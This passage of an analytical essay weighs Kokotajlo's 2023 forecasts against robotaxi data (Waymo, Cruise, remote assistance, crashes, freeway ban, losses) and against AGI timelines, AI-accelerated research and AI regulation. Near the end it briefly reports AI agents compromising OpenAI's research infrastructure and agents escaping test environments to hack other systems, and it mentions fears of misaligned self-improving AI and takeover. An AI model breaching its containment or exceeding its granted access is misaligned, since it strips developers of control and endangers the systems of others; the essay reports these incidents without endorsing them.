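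Cruise's cars seemed to need far more help. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that the figure counted every session a car opened with staff, including many that ended before anyone had looked at them. He said the cars often opened a session before it was clear they needed help, and that staff were assisting them for 2–4% of driving time.

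Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in which Waymo's remote team helped a car in California in the third quarter of 2026, or one about every 205 miles. Taken at face value, Cruise's cars needed help 40 to 80 times as often as Waymo's. But Cruise's figure includes requests that needed no human answer, and the California figure counts only stops, so it may miss help that a car received while moving. Even if nine in ten of Cruise's sessions had needed no human answer, the rest would have come every 25 to 50 miles, still four to eight times as often as Waymo's stops.

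Waymo's roughly 2,100 cars in the state average less than one stop each per day. That is too infrequent to count as watching the ride, so Waymo passes this part of Kokotajlo's test on any ordinary reading. But its service still depends on remote staff being on call, and the rate of stops per mile did not improve between the second quarter and the third. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces standards for such staff, which treats them as a lasting part of the business.

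The cost of the assistants is unlikely to prevent a much larger service. At Waymo's rate of about four stops per 100 rides, a million rides a day would produce 40,000 stops. If each took a person five minutes, the work would fill only about 420 eight-hour shifts a day.

### Crashes, near misses and regulators

Waymo and Baidu both say their own robotaxis are safer than human drivers. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, said in November 2026 that robotaxis had a safety record about ten times as good as that of human drivers, 凤凰网 reported.

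California's figures also come from Waymo's filings, but the state defines a collision as any contact, however minor. Waymo reported 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, although its cars drove 18% further. The rate fell from about 10 per million miles to 6.0, the lowest in the seven quarters for which Hubbard has comparable data. These figures cannot be used to test the claim about human drivers, who seldom report minor contact, but they show that rapid growth has not made collisions more frequent.

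By August 2026, Waymo had not driven enough miles for a reliable comparison of its fatal crash rate with that of human drivers. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, over some three trillion miles of driving, or one death for every 75 million miles. At that rate, average human drivers would be expected to cause two or three deaths over the 200 million miles that Waymo had driven.

Kokotajlo's robotaxi threshold of a million rides a day would mean about three billion miles a year at Waymo's present ratio of about eight miles driven per ride. At that mileage, cars as safe as average drivers would be involved in about 40 deaths a year, or about two if Waymo's 95% reduction also applied to deaths. A fleet of that size could not stay within Kokotajlo's limit of one or two deaths for long, so robotaxis can reach his threshold only if the public and regulators come to accept some deaths.

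So far, regulators have intervened well before that point. In January 2026 federal investigators opened an inquiry after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to Claims Journal, Waymo said the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to about 6 before the impact. Mawakana said a human driver could not have done as well. Investigators were already examining cars that had driven improperly near stopped school buses in Austin. Mawakana said new software had addressed that problem but not completely fixed it, because every situation with a bus is different.

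Freeway construction zones caused the most trouble. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May 2026 after several cars drove into closed sections, and in June it recalled almost 4,000 cars. The software had failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Waymo resumed freeway rides on 29 July (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

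The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the driverless cars there "an imminent hazard to public safety." A DMV spokesman said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* that the November incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets and recalled all 4,488 of its cars to correct how they respond to closed lanes and police hand signals, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Rides on ordinary streets continue, and the freeway ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

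Waymo said nobody was hurt on Route 101 and no car hit anything. The ban is good evidence for Kokotajlo's claim that high stakes slow robotaxis down, because Waymo lost an important part of its service over errors that did no physical harm. The errors are also an example of the long tail. Waymo had known about the problem with construction zones since May at the latest and had changed its software before returning to the freeways, but its cars still made the same kind of mistake.

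But the stakes have been less absolute than his AlphaStar comparison implied. In August 2026, between the two freeway suspensions, CPUC (2026) approved a Waymo expansion that Hubbard says covers 18 Californian counties, up from five. Cruise closed after one crash, but it had also misled investigators, so its closure is weak evidence about how regulators treat a company that reports its errors honestly. Waymo's experience suggests that serious errors more often set a robotaxi company back by months and reduce its territory than put it out of business.

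### Revenue and losses

Profit is the part of Kokotajlo's test that robotaxis are furthest from meeting. Alphabet reports Waymo's results only as part of a division called Other Bets. According to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, the division had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier.

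Other Bets also includes internet service and several other businesses, so its revenue is a poor measure of Waymo's. Other Bets made $365 million in revenue in the second quarter of 2024, almost the same as now, although Waymo's weekly rides have grown at least fivefold since that summer. Sacra estimates that Waymo's own revenue was running at $355 million a year in February 2026. At 400,000 rides a week, that is about $17 a ride.

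If we assume, for illustration, that half of the division's third-quarter loss came from Waymo, then Waymo lost roughly $140 per ride on about seven million rides. Much of that would be the cost of research and opening new cities, which a mature service could spread over many more passengers. But Octus reports that Waymo is "EBITDA-negative", meaning it loses money even before counting interest, tax and the declining value of its cars.

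Empty driving makes this harder. In California, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may be preparing new areas, or that the partial return to freeways left cars badly placed. Lenders provided Waymo with another $5 billion in October 2026, so investors evidently expect the economics to improve.

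### How long a million rides a day would take

If rides multiply by a factor *g* each year, growing from *r* rides a day to a million takes ln(1,000,000 / *r*) / ln *g* years. Waymo's stated 500,000 rides a week is about 71,000 a day, which would have to grow 14-fold to reach a million. Starting from the estimates for September 2026 gives a somewhat shorter time.

| Starting point | Increase needed | Rides triple yearly | Rides double yearly | Rides grow 50% yearly |
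|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 500,000 a week | 14-fold | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 6.5 years |
| Waymo, 630,000 a week | 11-fold | 2.2 years | 3.5 years | 5.9 years |
| All operators, 150,000 a day | 7-fold | 1.7 years | 2.7 years | 4.7 years |

Waymo's rides more than tripled in 2025, but growth has since slowed. Weekly rides grew by about 90% a year between April 2025, when there were 250,000, and September 2026, when there were an estimated 630,000. Rides in California, Waymo's oldest large market after Phoenix, grew by 50%. Doubling each year is therefore a reasonable middle case. At that rate, all operators together would reach the threshold in mid-2029, and Waymo alone would reach it in autumn 2030. At 50% a year, the range would be 2031 to 2033.

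Waymo would also need some 42,000 cars to provide a million rides a day, more than nine times its present fleet, if each car gave about 24 rides a day as its Californian robotaxis do. The fleet grew from just over 2,500 cars in February 2026 to 4,488 in November, a rate slightly faster than the yearly doubling that Kokotajlo had said would change his mind. However, most of that growth came before June, and the fleet grew by only 16% in the next five months.

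## Progress towards AGI and Kokotajlo's forecasts since 2023

### Kokotajlo's forecasts

In August 2023, Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50%. His forecast had hardly changed by that November, when LessWrong published *AI Timelines*, a discussion between him, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI. Each gave a median forecast for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. This milestone is easier to reach than AGI as the post defines it, since a program can do a job without being better at it than the best human.

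In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company builds a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence within months of one another in 2027. Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved to 2028 while he was writing it, and Astral Codex Ten introduced the scenario with the line "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated." Later that year he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that his median was 2029. He put 80–90% of his probability on roughly the next ten years and the rest on a much longer wait.

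Part of that delay came from a better forecasting model. Kokotajlo also cited a trial by METR in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI assistants but believed they were working faster. He reasoned that if AI was barely speeding up programming, a large speed-up was probably still some way off.

In 2026 Kokotajlo again moved his forecasts earlier. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on measurable targets was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with such a system would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly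 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

The largest change came on 10 November, when Kokotajlo and five co-authors forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. That milestone is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

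| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast | Compared with AGI in the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | AGI | 50% by 2027 | the same |
| November 2023 | AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs | median 2027 | easier |
| Late 2025 | AGI, not precisely defined | median 2029 | uncertain |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | median mid-2028 | software engineering only |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 | AI research only |
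| November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, a range for all six authors | nearly the same |

The last milestone is the closest match to the post's definition, so Kokotajlo has returned to roughly his original forecast, though three fewer years remain for it to come true. The main cause was a METR study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Their methods put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data about a single company.

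Others reacted to the same study. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano, whose lost bets on self-driving cars had barely changed his forecasts, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

Self-driving cars hardly figure in these forecasts. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo expected companies to automate AI research, then build superintelligence, and then turn to robots, including autonomous vehicles. He thought a company with superintelligence would probably buy car factories or work with their owners to produce the robots. The indirect method of 2023 follows the same order. This order makes vehicles a product of AGI, and it gives no date by which existing robotaxi services might reach a million rides a day.

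### AI in late 2026 and the post's definition

Epoch AI has tested AI on its own staff's work, which is close to the post's definition. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In an earlier test, a senior researcher tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task.

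The 65% is the share of requirements the work met, not a success rate. A report that meets two-thirds of its requirements may still be useless to the person who asked for it. Even a perfect score would show only that AI could do these jobs to Epoch's standard, whereas the standard in the post is outperforming the best humans.

In mathematics, AI has already reached that level on some problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results from an internal model, many of them with formal proofs. They included an algorithm that multiplies whole numbers in slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps, where *n* is the number of digits. This was widely believed to be impossible, according to the mathematician David Harvey. But AGI in the post's sense has to excel at *every* important remote task, so an AI that is brilliant at proofs but mediocre at planning would not qualify.

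The gap in reliability is wider. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark forecasts with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggested that the best AI in September could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. The equivalent figure was about 12 minutes in OpenAI's records and 9 minutes in Google's. The benchmark estimate was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

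These figures probably understate what the agents can do. Naam discusses the objection that some tasks were impossible. If one request in five cannot be met, no agent can succeed 80% of the time, however short the tasks are. Anthropic may also be well ahead of both companies. Still, an employer who had to check every task longer than 15 minutes would not have a drop-in replacement for a remote worker, and one would expect such a gap from Karpathy's march of nines.

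### AI doing AI research

OpenAI has taken the first steps of the indirect method. By September 2026 it had what it called an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for a full automated researcher.

OpenAI followed this in November with figures for the tasks its researchers give to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share that agents finished unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the code that serves models to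 users.

The rise reflects both better models and changes in what the researchers delegated. For example, a laboratory might at first give its agents only serving code, at which they succeed 25% of the time. If 39% of their tasks then become checks on training runs, which they complete more reliably, the overall success rate rises to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

A success rate also doesn't translate directly into the speed of research. If AI instantly did a share *p* of the researchers' work and the rest took as long as before, the same research would go 1 / (1 − *p*) times as fast. With *p* = 46%, the limit is 1.85. The actual gain from OpenAI's agents could be much smaller, since the 46% covers only delegated tasks of one length, and people have to find and repair the failures. It could also be larger if agents run useful experiments that people wouldn't have had time for.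 Computing power limits how many they can run, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck.

Anthropic uses a different measure: the share of its AI research and development led by its model Claude, weighted by human working time. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that delegating tasks is several steps short of automating research. He says software companies still need engineers even though AI now writes nearly all their code, and that the benefit to users remains unclear. He expects people to keep doing whatever work between tasks can't be specified well enough to hand over.

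To measure the speed of AI progress, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying data on Anthropic's released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. They were confident that growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

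Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it multiplies progress by 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 at METR's main figure of 1.9, but by only 1.32 at 1.4. Outsiders cannot settle which figure is nearer the truth, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative from the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

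Cotra, whose wording Kokotajlo had borrowed for his definition of AGI, thinks a doubling would be a bigger event than it sounds. Her argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, as Cotra (2026) sets it out, has three steps:

- Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add up. Let compute grow at rate *c* and efficiency at rate *s*. To double the total while *c* stays the same, efficiency must grow at 2(*s* + *c*) − *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times its old rate. Cotra puts this at 2.5 to 3, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
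- Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so going 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
- Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner at the new pace, so keeping it up takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount by now.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which roughly matches the tenfold figure. But programmers in METR's earlier trial misjudged how AI affected their own work, and the tenfold figure depends heavily on the square root in the second step. OpenAI's researchers still complain about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". When asked about specific ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said that OpenAI's coding agent helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

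Kokotajlo was right that AI would begin to speed up AI research, though the size of the effect is uncertain. His claim that nothing in AI research is harder than driving safely looks weaker. Waymo already runs a commercial driverless service, but AI laboratories still need human researchers. The hardest part of research to automate so far has been judging which experiments are worth running, which he had listed as a possible exception. His guess about the companies' priorities has held up better, since OpenAI and Anthropic are using their research agents to build their next models.

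### Whether AI failures are forgiven

Kokotajlo thought that an AI developer, unlike a robotaxi company, could make mistakes and carry on. The day after OpenAI released its mathematical results, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. This is the kind of mistake he had in mind, and it was easy to correct.

More serious failures have also interrupted work only briefly. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. After what it calls the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Other research continued, and some of the paused work resumed under tighter controls.

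In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure systems after early evidence that it might have critical cyberattack abilities. The computing power allotted to Astra-class models in the affected training fell by a further 59% in a week. Researchers used the freed processors for other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. A robotaxi company that loses access to a city's streets cannot redeploy its cars as easily.

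Cruise lost its permits after one crash that it misreported, and Waymo lost access to California's freeways over errors that hurt nobody. OpenAI had a security failure far worse than the insulting chatbots in Kokotajlo's example, yet it decided itself what to stop and for how long. This contrast supports his argument about stakes, although no AI agent in these incidents physically injured anyone.

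The argument may weaken as AI improves. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause because they think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, which means ensuring that it pursues the goals its developers intend. They expect very bad results if a misaligned one starts improving itself. This fear is compatible with Kokotajlo's 2023 point about individual tasks, but he now thinks at least one error in building AGI could be much worse than a car crash.

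### Permits and reporting duties

Kokotajlo's prediction about red tape is easiest to check in California. A robotaxi company there needs DMV permits to test and deploy its cars, and Public Utilities Commission permits to carry passengers and charge for driverless rides. Officials can refuse any of these permits before the company carries its first customer.

The new AI laws mostly require developers to publish and report. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) sets out the duties in California and New York, and The Next Web described the European Commission's powers in August 2026.

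| Rules | Approval in advance | Publishing and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California's robotaxi permits | required for testing, deployment and paid rides | regular data on driving, collisions and rides |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | none | safety framework; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | none, but large developers register | safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
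| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | none | risk assessments; reports of serious incidents |

In New York, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But it uses these powers after a company has built the model, whereas a robotaxi company has to wait for permission.

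Kokotajlo's prediction has therefore been correct so far. His remark that a company could build AGI without reporting it is no longer quite true in California, where SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Europe's rules are less clear. Reuters reported on 4 December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, a company could build and test AGI in its own data centre before most of the Act applied to it.
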